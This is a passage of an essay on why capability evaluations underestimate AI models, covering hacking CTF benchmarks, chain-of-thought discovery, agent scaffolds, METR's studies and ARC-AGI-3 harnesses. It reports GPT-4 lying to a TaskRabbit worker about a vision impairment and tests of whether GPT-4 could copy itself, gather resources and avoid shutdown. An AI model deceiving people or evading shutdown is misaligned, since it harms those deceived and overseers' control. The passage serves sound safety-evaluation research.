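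Turtayev and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, then did the same for another benchmark, and their paper gives enough detail to show what made the difference. The benchmark uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a practice system with deliberate weaknesses. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 such exercises from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the first published test. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 they used, and took this as a sign of low hacking ability. That September, a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100.

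Palisade left out 15 exercises that were broken or needed images or unavailable websites. It first rebuilt an agent much like the original one, which allowed the model ten actions per exercise. The model could see only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues found that the model often discovered the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

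They then removed these limits one by one. The new agent kept the full history, showed more of each result and allowed up to 30 turns. It ran on a system with more of the standard software that the model had tried to use. It also used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each action, and paused once to make a plan.

| Model and set-up | Exercises solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
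| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), original design, one attempt | 40 |
| The same, up to ten attempts | 53 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), original design, one attempt | 26 |
| The same, up to ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, new design, up to five attempts | 79 |
| The same, with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

The published comparison of Palisade's 95% with the earlier 29%, 40% and 72% overstates what agent design achieved, because the four scores come from different models and partly different exercises. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the exercises that Palisade kept, its score on those would have been 85%. The results for GPT-4o alone are more informative. On the same 85 exercises, it went from solving 26 to solving 79 with no change to the model, while ten attempts with the original design had brought it only to 43.

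No single feature explains the result. Removing any one part of the final design, such as the extra software or the planning step, reduced the number of exercises solved by between two and eight. Most of the parts also did not depend on recent inventions. ReAct was public by March 2023, before anyone ran the first published tests on this benchmark. An exception is a GPT-4o feature that makes the model write commands in a fixed format, but the agent still solved 73 exercises without it.

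Memorization could account for some of the successes, because solutions to public exercises may appear in a model's training data. Turtayev and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, and it got nine right. Excluding those nine would leave the success rate at about 95%. However, the model may have memorized other flags that it could produce only after seeing the files, and Turtayev and colleagues concluded that part of the benchmark was probably in its training data. Memorization affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between the two designs, because both used GPT-4o.

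The earlier testers seem to have been limited more by time and test design than by a lack of ideas. A benchmark's designers want a simple agent with fixed limits, so that others can compare models on equal terms, but a low score under those limits is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Palisade's scores rose over several weeks of work on the agent. Turtayev and colleagues report that the DeepMind researchers also saw a reason to allow more attempts, because the model often included the right action among its options but did not rank it first.

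By September 2026, researchers were using InterCode's exercises to test much weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) gives them to small language models that run on a local machine. The agent comes from a ready-made framework and can run commands, submit a flag, learn whether the flag was right and try again, so testers no longer have to write such a program from scratch. The benchmark has had little left to measure in stronger models since 2024. Turtayev and colleagues recommended harder sets of exercises for them, but when a strong model fails on a harder set, testers still face the original problem of finding out whether the model or the agent was at fault.

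### Whether testers can try every known method

A developer could object that each of these failures looks avoidable only because someone has since identified the right method and task. Before release, testers have many methods and tasks to choose from. Ten methods that a tester can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, and trying each combination on 500 tasks would take 512,000 tests. Most would reveal nothing, and running them all would delay the release.

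This is a good argument against expecting complete coverage, but the medical and hacking results did not require it. In both, the gains came largely from letting the model reason before it answered or acted, and from giving it several tries. These methods also work in other fields. Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt unchanged on eight sets of non-medical exam questions, including law, accounting and electrical engineering. It beat plain zero-shot prompts by 7.3 points on average, almost the same gain as in medicine. A tester could therefore combine the few most successful methods into one set-up and run it once on each of the 500 tasks.

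The right method is harder to choose in advance than it looks in hindsight. Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a published technique that explores several lines of action in parallel, and it did no better than their simpler agent. They still reached 95%. A tester limited to one method might have chosen Tree of Thoughts, but testers who can try several do not need to know beforehand which will work.

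How many of these methods are worth applying depends on how much harm a missed ability could do. By Hand's formula, several weeks of work on an agent would not be justified to test French translation. The same work would be justified to test hacking, since a developer that wrongly concludes that a model is harmless may release it without safeguards. There are also far fewer abilities this dangerous than things a model might do, which makes a thorough search for them more practical.

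The objection is stronger when it concerns tasks. Getting web-page code from GPT-3 didn't require a clever technique, but someone had to think of asking for it. OpenAI had a clue because it had already seen the model write Python. Without such a clue, a standard set of methods doesn't help, because testers never apply it to the task that matters.

Testers can use the right method and still miss a capability if the method has endless versions, as rewording a prompt does. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether GPT-3 could tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers tried several phrasings without success and suggested that the model was weak at comparing two pieces of text. Gwern reports that better prompts later raised the score above 70%.

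## Step-by-step reasoning and the claim that nobody had the insight

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its working before answering, is the best-known case of a new kind of prompt revealing an ability. OpenAI did not use it in its published tests of GPT-3, where the model had to answer each arithmetic problem immediately. By 2022, researchers were using it to get far better results on mathematical problems from models of similar size.

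One defence of OpenAI's testers is that nobody had thought of such a prompt yet, so more testing with the methods they knew would not have revealed the ability. Whether this is right depends on who knew about such prompts and when they knew.

### Why writing out the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that example, the model wrote that 23 – 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

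A person doing arithmetic can hold a partial result in mind while working out the next step. *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021) suggests that a model like GPT-3 has no comparable memory and can only keep a partial result by writing it into the text, where it becomes part of the input for the next token. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation without writing anything down, and it often guesses wrong.

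Gwern also gives a simple way to calculate how errors build up. Suppose a problem has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The model then solves the problem with probability *p*ⁿ. For five steps, this is about 59% when *p* is 90% and about 95% when *p* is 99%. Writing out the steps raises *p*, because each step becomes a small problem whose inputs are already in the text.

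| Chance of getting each step right | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% adds 9 points to the chance of solving a one-step problem and 55 points to the chance of solving a ten-step problem. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern. On GSM8K, the hardest of their five sets of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On the easiest problems, which needed a single calculation, scores fell or barely rose.

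Real errors are more complicated than the formula assumes, since a second mistake can cancel the first. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model, reached the right answer, and found that two did so by luck. They also read 50 with wrong answers. In 46% of these, the reasoning was correct except for a small slip, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings, which better arithmetic would not have fixed.

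Writing out the steps helps models a lot, but base models don't usually do it without being told. Gwern's explanation is that people rarely show their work in the kind of text GPT-3 learned to imitate. In that text, a question is usually followed directly by its answer, so a base model goes straight to the answer unless the prompt steers it towards something else.

### Written reasoning before GPT-3

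Researchers had trained models to write out their reasoning well before 2020. Wei and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to produce intermediate steps in ordinary language. Rajani and colleagues also used written explanations as training material in 2019. The drawback was that someone had to write many good explanations, which takes much longer than writing only the answers.

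With hindsight, the few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper needed only one more change, which was to include the intermediate steps in their examples. Writing these explanations would have taken little work, since a prompt needs about eight of them, compared with thousands for a training set.

But the earlier work trained models on explanations, and it did not show that a model without such training would become more accurate by imitating the reasoning in a prompt. A tester in early 2020 could have known both methods without evidence that they would work together.

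### What players and hobbyists did in 2020

Gwern credits early users of OpenAI's interface and players of AI Dungeon, an online text adventure game, with first getting GPT-3 to reason step by step, in July 2020. They were not running a research project. According to Mind Matters (2020), the game's creator, Nick Walton, announced a version that month called Dragon, which ran on a GPT-3 model. Players found that Dragon failed at most simple multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly, but could often solve them if the player started a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem step by step.

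Gamers on 4chan seem to have been among the first to get step-by-step reasoning from a model with a prompt alone. Researchers had already used the technique in training, so "invented" is too strong a word in the title of Reisner's 2026 article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", which Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists.

Zachary Robertson left a more detailed record in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, which explains how he got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first asked it how to do this recursively, by dealing with one item and then repeating the procedure on the rest. Its first explanation started with an empty list, which has no items to take. He pointed this out, and several more questions led to a workable plan.

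Robertson then divided the work between two copies of the model. One copy took the first number off the list, and the other added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the second copy produced totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21, the correct sum. He had to regenerate two replies that did not answer the question.

GPT-3 had more trouble with larger numbers. It once answered 483 when asked for 455 + 38, because it had not carried the 1. After Robertson explained the mistake, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but then answered 1241 for 115 + 23.

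Robertson chose the steps, passed the results from one copy to the other and corrected the mistakes. One reader commented that demonstrations like this can make GPT-3 look more impressive than it is by hiding how much of the work the human does, but thought this was happening only a little here. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a patient person could do with GPT-3 than of what GPT-3 could do alone.

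Dialogues posted by a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid came closer to showing the model's own ability. According to Reynolds and McDonell, they got GPT-3 to break problems into steps and to follow procedures such as checking every possibility in turn, with impressive results on mathematical problems. The posts from 2020 show that people had the idea, but not how reliably it worked, because people tend to post their successes and we don't know how many attempts failed.

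Other people had trouble getting similar results. One reader commented on Robertson's post that, even with Dragon switched on, the answers were much weaker and grew more confused as the conversation went on. Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too soon. He had estimated in the post that a patient person could reproduce the results in an hour, but he also appears to have written a later comment admitting that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he almost quit several times.

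Dragon was also not quite the model that OpenAI had tested. According to Walton's announcement, Dragon was fine-tuned on data from the game, which was full of conversations between characters. This might have made it unusually good at continuing a dialogue in which a character explains a calculation. But the fine-tuning was probably not essential, because Gwern also credits users of OpenAI's own interface with the discovery.

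In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell turned these informal experiments into a general method. They argued that GPT-3 was bad at predicting text when the writer would have done a lot of silent reasoning between one word and the next, and that a prompt could partly solve this by bringing the reasoning into the text. In one prompt, they proposed splitting the problem into steps, without giving any solved examples. This prompt appeared 15 months before the paper that made "Let's think step by step" famous.

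### The published results

Larger research groups took longer to arrive at step-by-step reasoning, and some began by training models to do it. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written solutions in GSM8K. It then solved 33% of the test problems, or 55% when a second model checked its solutions. That November, Nye and colleagues described "scratchpads", in which language models write down intermediate computations.

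Wei and colleagues used only prompts. They wrote eight examples by hand, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and did not tune the wording to improve the scores. They used the same eight examples for four of their five sets of mathematical problems. For the fifth, which was multiple-choice, they took four examples from its training portion. They compared chain-of-thought prompting with ordinary few-shot prompting on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

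The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. This was slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its checker, and it used eight examples instead of a training set.

The exact wording of the examples was not critical. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same questions, and the first writer also wrote a shorter set. All of these versions beat ordinary prompting by a large margin on LaMDA. So did random examples from GSM8K's training set, which already came with written solutions. Once that dataset was public, a tester could have got much of the gain by pasting eight of its solutions into a prompt.

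Wei and colleagues also tested three explanations for the improvement, using LaMDA and PaLM. The first was that the model only needed to write down the right equation, so they removed the words from the reasoning and kept the equation. This helped on problems with one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, where the difficult part is turning a story into an equation.

The improvement might also have come from extra computation, since a longer response gives the model more rounds of processing before its final answer. To test this, the researchers had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation before it answered. The model did about as well as with ordinary prompting, so the extra computation alone did not explain the gain.

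In the third variation, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and the scores were again about the same as with ordinary prompting. If the examples had helped only by getting the model to recall relevant knowledge, this order should have raised scores too. To make use of its reasoning, the model has to write it before the answer.

Wei and colleagues note that other research on explanations usually puts the explanation after the answer. A tester in 2020 who copied that format would have seen no improvement, and might reasonably have concluded that explanations do not help GPT-3 with arithmetic. A tester who asked only for equations could have been misled in the same way on harder problems. The successful prompt looks obvious now partly because people have forgotten the similar prompts that fail.

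In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write its reasoning. They then sent the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that it would finish with a number. "Let's think step by step" worked unchanged on several kinds of task and was the most famous of the 16 wordings they compared.

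The table gives results for text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model used for most of the experiments. MultiArith is a set of word problems that take several steps but are easier than those in GSM8K.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

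The second row is close to the procedure in the GPT-3 paper. With two answer-only examples, the model scored 33.7% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, almost exactly the same as with eight. A tester who kept adding examples and saw the MultiArith score level off at about a third would naturally have mistaken that for the limit of the model's ability.

"Let's think step by step" did not help on a test of common-sense knowledge or on the two simplest sets of arithmetic problems. Some of the improvements also depend on how Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. With a different phrase for requesting the answer, it rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. The MultiArith result depends less on the phrasing. With the other phrase, the score still rose from 22.7%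 to 79.3%.

None of these figures comes from the GPT-3 that OpenAI tested in 2020. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions, using data collected through its interface up to June 2021. By then users had been sharing step-by-step dialogues for nearly a year, so the extra training may have included similar text. Wei and colleagues' GPT-3 results also come from instruction-trained versions. Kojima and colleagues did test the original GPT-3, but in a separate comparison of model sizes.

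PaLM's results suggest that the method did not depend on instruction training. PaLM was a base model, and "Let's think step by step" raised its score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. But PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out two years later, so we can't tell from its results how much GPT-3 would have gained when it was released.

### Gains that appeared only in very large models

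Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and scored lower than with ordinary prompts. Gwern puts the threshold at about 80 billion. Neither number is exact, because researchers could test only the sizes that existed. LaMDA, for example, came in versions with 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 versions jumped from about 7 billion to 175 billion.

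The formula for multi-step problems helps explain this. A small model may get each step right only half the time even when it writes the steps out, and would then solve about 3% of five-step problems. Raising its reliability to 60% per step would increase that to only 8%, a gain that is easy to overlook in a small test. Gwern adds that small models may not understand from the prompt what they are supposed to do.

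Wei and colleagues examined the errors of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that the larger 540-billion-parameter version corrected many of those caused by a missing step or a misunderstanding of the question.

The threshold applies to prompting and is less informative about models that developers have specially trained to reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such models as still new in 2024.

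Because of the threshold, GPT-3's testers could not have learned the technique from earlier models. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as having ten times as many parameters as any previous language model of its kind. Anyone who tried step-by-step prompts on GPT-2 or another model from before 2020 would probably have seen no benefit. Testers usually tried prompts on a small model before running the large one, but this would also have misled them, since the small model's scores would have given them a reason to drop the idea.

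This is the best argument that the ability was not foreseeable, but it is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's results showed that GPT-3 could do more with a prompt than smaller models could, so the testers had a general reason to think that a prompt that failed on small models might work on the large one. They also had access to the large model and could have tried the prompt on it without first seeing evidence from an earlier model that it was worth trying.

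### Whether nobody had the insight

According to Gwern, users had discovered step-by-step prompting by the end of July 2020, about seven weeks after OpenAI opened its interface. Hobbyists would probably not have found the method so quickly if it had required a rare insight.

It is uncertain how many of them found it independently. Gwern reports that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, so some of the early examples may be copies of others, and Robertson described his own idea as unoriginal. But Gwern also says that EleutherAI and several academic groups rediscovered the method later, so a capable team could probably have thought of it too.

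OpenAI's results also contained a clue. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only a quarter of the four-digit ones, even though four-digit addition uses the same steps, repeated for more digits. A model that can do each step but makes too many errors when combining them without writing anything down would be expected to show this pattern. The evidence was not conclusive, because GPT-3 may also have struggled with how its tokens divided long numbers, but both explanations were reasons to try having the model write out the calculation digit by digit.

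Testing step-by-step reasoning would have taken little effort. On 50 MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 would be expected to solve about 9 when it answers directly and about 39 when it reasons first. A team could have tested 20 ideas on 50 problems each with 1,000 prompts. Most would not have helped, including plausible ones such as asking for an explanation after the answer. The original GPT-3 might have improved much less than text-davinci-002, but even a rise from 9 correct answers to 20 would have been easy to notice.

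Testers could therefore probably have found the ability in the spring of 2020 with the tools they already had. It is less clear whether they could have foreseen it. They had reasons to try something like step-by-step reasoning, but they also had many other ideas to choose from, there was no earlier model on which it had worked, and a closely related format would have failed. A reasonable team could have missed it in a first round of testing. A team trying to find the most GPT-3 could do at arithmetic would have had less excuse, since most people learn to show their working at school.

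The claim that nobody had the insight is much weaker for later models. The method was public from July 2020 and appeared in a paper in February 2021. Yet Wei and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rae and colleagues as evidence that language models did poorly on reasoning tasks with ordinary few-shot prompts and often improved little as they got larger. Reynolds and McDonell had observed that people shared most successful prompting techniques on blogs and social media. During those months, a tester who read the forums where players and hobbyists posted their experiments would have known about a method that many published evaluations still left out.

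## Abilities that depended on tools, agents or model updates that came later

People could get step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 just by changing the prompt. Using a model as an agent also requires software, and some of the software people used with GPT-4 did not exist when OpenAI released the model. Software written after a model's release can therefore be an enabling condition, and so can a later update to the model.

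When an ability depended on something that came later, testers can be excused for missing it only if they could not have supplied that thing, or a reasonable substitute, before release. Testers can write a short program themselves, but they usually depend on the developer to train a model that can take in longer texts. If the developer later changed the model itself, the version the testers had may never have had the ability.

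### How a scaffold turns text into actions

An outside tester's chemistry scaffold for GPT-4 is an example of this loop. The goal in the prompt was to find a compound for sale with properties similar to the leukaemia drug dasatinib. GPT-4 wrote some reasoning about what was needed, then the name of a tool and an input for it. The scaffold picked out the name and the input, ran the tool, added the result to the text under the label "Observation", and sent the longer text back as the next prompt. This repeated until GPT-4 wrote a final answer.

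The loop lets a model recover from mistakes. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-4 gave the tool that modifies compounds a compound's name, "AZD0530". The tool accepted only SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, so it returned an error. With the error in its prompt, GPT-4 used another tool to look up the compound's SMILES.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had already described the format of thoughts, actions and observations in *ReAct* in October 2022, five months before GPT-4's launch. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of the largest PaLM model and gave it commands for searching Wikipedia, finding a phrase on a page and submitting an answer. On a fact-checking test, PaLM was right 60.9% of the time with ReAct and 56.3% with chain-of-thought prompting alone. On questions that required combining several articles, it scored slightly lower with ReAct,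 at 27.4% compared with 29.4%.

ReAct did better on tasks that consist mainly of actions. In a text-based game about household chores and a simulated online shop, its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher than those of systems trained on thousands of tasks or more. But Yao and colleagues found that the model often repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

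*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason for ReAct's success. It attributes the results on tasks like the household game to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and finds that even using synonyms affected performance. If this is right, a tester who used ReAct with poorly matched examples might have wrongly concluded that a model made a poor agent.

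### The agent test before GPT-4's release

The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers built a scaffold, a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down if it ran on a rented server with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model.

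The tasks included sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity and hiring people online. OpenAI reported that preliminary tests had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The Center had tested several early versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that the final one could take in longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses in the earlier versions.

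The best-known episode from these tests involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers' group later became METR, and METR's *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had.

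The team prompted GPT-4 to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands by hand and typed back what was on each page. The researcher interpreted unclear commands leniently. After the worker had set up an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, GPT-4 encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

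GPT-4 then wrote the message about its eyesight without further help, but it never got into the account. By the time it submitted the worker's answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, possibly because the researcher's manual browsing was so slow. METR says it allowed this sort of help to explore abilities just beyond what models could do alone. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie during a task, but weak evidence that it could hire someone unaided.

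The team later ran a fuller test without such hints. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks.

### What AutoGPT and Voyager showed

On March 30, 2023, 16 days after GPT-4's launch, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's models into agents. The user entered an objective and up to five smaller goals. AutoGPT then had the model break the work into subtasks and carry them out by browsing the web and managing files. The project soon topped the list of trending software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

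AutoGPT made agents popular, but it was unreliable. It often repeated subtasks it had finished, and it invented information. When a *Wired* journalist asked it to find a public figure's email address, it failed to do so accurately. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

AutoGPT did not contradict the Alignment Research Center's finding, because it did not show GPT-4 surviving and gathering resources on its own. The Center's scaffold already had a similar loop, with written reasoning, code and delegation to copies of the model. The main change was that anyone with an account could now run such an agent on their own tasks.

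Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is a better example of a scaffold that revealed something new. Minecraft players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools from wood, stone, iron and finally diamond. The agent, described in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023), ran on GPT-4's launch version without fine-tuning, so a later model update cannot explain its results.

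Voyager's scaffold prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that suits the character's current situation and write a program to carry it out. The scaffold runs the program in the game and returns error messages and other feedback, such as a note that the character needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the program. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold stores the program in a library under a description of what it does. The scaffold retrieves the five most relevant programs from this library for each new task.

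Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, AutoGPT and Reflexion, a version of ReAct in which the model also reflects on its mistakes. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds an agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
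| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

A tester who had tried only ReAct would have concluded that GPT-4 could not even make a wooden tool. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices of which task to do next with random ones, the number of different items Voyager found fell by 93%. Without the check on whether a task was complete, it fell by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

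The comparison is limited because each agent had only three runs, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft themselves. Unlike a human player, Voyager could not see the screen and controlled the character through ready-made commands. It sometimes set itself impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

OpenAI's testers could probably have built something like Voyager, because the software for controlling Minecraft already existed and the agent needed no access to GPT-4's parameters. But they could hardly have foreseen its success, because they had little reason to choose Minecraft over thousands of other tasks, and much of that success came from parts designed for open-ended exploration. They could much more easily have anticipated the general idea that a model can improve a program by running it and reading the errors.

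### How much later training added to GPT-4

After GPT-4's launch, scaffolds improved and OpenAI kept training the model. In March 2024, METR published a study comparing the effects of these two changes.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. They included programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, a small machine-learning experiment, hard science questions with web access, and rough estimates of unknown quantities. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The agents had stopped improving by the time they reached that limit, so a higher one would probably not have helped.

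METR began with a simple agent that could only run commands and Python code. With the GPT-4 base model, this agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks, even though the prompt included a demonstration of how an agent behaves. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same agent succeeded on 30%. The difference was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when METR ran both in its best scaffold.

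METR then kept the June version of GPT-4 and improved the agent. It adjusted the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organising the model's reasoning. In the final agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions picked the best. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

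That rise was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the rise could be due to METR's choice of tasks. The improvements may still have helped, but the results suggest that their effect was much smaller than that of OpenAI's training.

METR also ran two more elaborate agents, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a widely used implementation of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its simple agent with the same model. This makes it less likely that waiting for AutoGPT would have changed the Alignment Research Center's conclusion in 2023.

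The 25-point gain from training includes the effects of both OpenAI's training before the March launch and its June update, so it does not measure how much GPT-4 improved after release. The Center had tested early versions from some point in this process, so its results could have been too low even with a perfect scaffold.

METR's results also don't show whether the training taught GPT-4 new skills or led it to use skills it already had. If the skills were new, no test of an earlier version could have found them. If GPT-4 already had them, testers might have drawn them out by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI could do that but the Center could not, so the lack of a later update is a better excuse for outside testers than for the developer.

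METR says the training gain may look too large because it spent only a day or two on the prompt for the base model. It also chose tasks that it expected to be of suitable difficulty for its agents. For some of the 12 task groups, it first tried a newer GPT-4 agent on a few of the tasks and included the group only if the agent had some success. METR says that selecting tasks this way may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

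Other limits suggest that METR underestimated what better elicitation could achieve. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed just one kind of training, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Few of the tasks were dangerous, and outsiders might have found more room for improvement on dangerous tasks because OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less on them. METR treated the figures as a rough guide to the safety margin that developers should leave, and expected that substantial gains were still possible.

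### Longer context windows

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds about 20 examples of 100 tokens each, so testers in 2020 could not have put a thousand such examples in one prompt. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,280.

The extra examples help on some tasks but not others. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested models on ordinary tasks with increasingly long prompts. In mathematics, larger and stronger models gained more from the added examples. Summaries improved slightly, translation showed no clear pattern, and scores on one set of science questions did not change. When models had to complete sequences of brackets, performance rose until the prompt reached about 16,000 tokens and then fell.

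Testers have a strong excuse for missing an ability that depends on hundreds of examples if the model's context window is short, because they cannot lengthen the window by writing a program. But these results come from newer models trained to handle long texts, so they do not show that GPT-3 would have gained as much from a longer window. If it would have, testers might have achieved a similar gain by fine-tuning it on the same examples.

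Agents also need long context windows, since every tool result takes up space. In the TaskRabbit test, the scaffold warned GPT-4 that it was about to run out of space before the worker had replied. A scaffold can delete or summarise older text to make space, but this may remove information that the model needs.

### One model and two harnesses in 2026

Decisions about what a model keeps in its context window can still make a large difference to its performance. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

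In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it grew too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

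| How much Astra reasoned | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning setting on the adapter than with the maximum setting on the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

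ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models fairly, giving every developer's model the same simple interface. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

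ARC Prize published both of Astra's results on launch day, so the higher score was not a post-release discovery. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared in July, after Sol's low official score puzzled the company. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

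When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction. The higher score required no new invention, because OpenAI already used both settings in its products. ARC Prize had left them out to keep the comparison fair, much as benchmark designers had done with the hacking exercises.

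*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, makes a similar claim about a model from another developer. It reports that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%, completed every level with the Strands Agents harness. Strands Agents was testing its own product, so this result needs independent confirmation.

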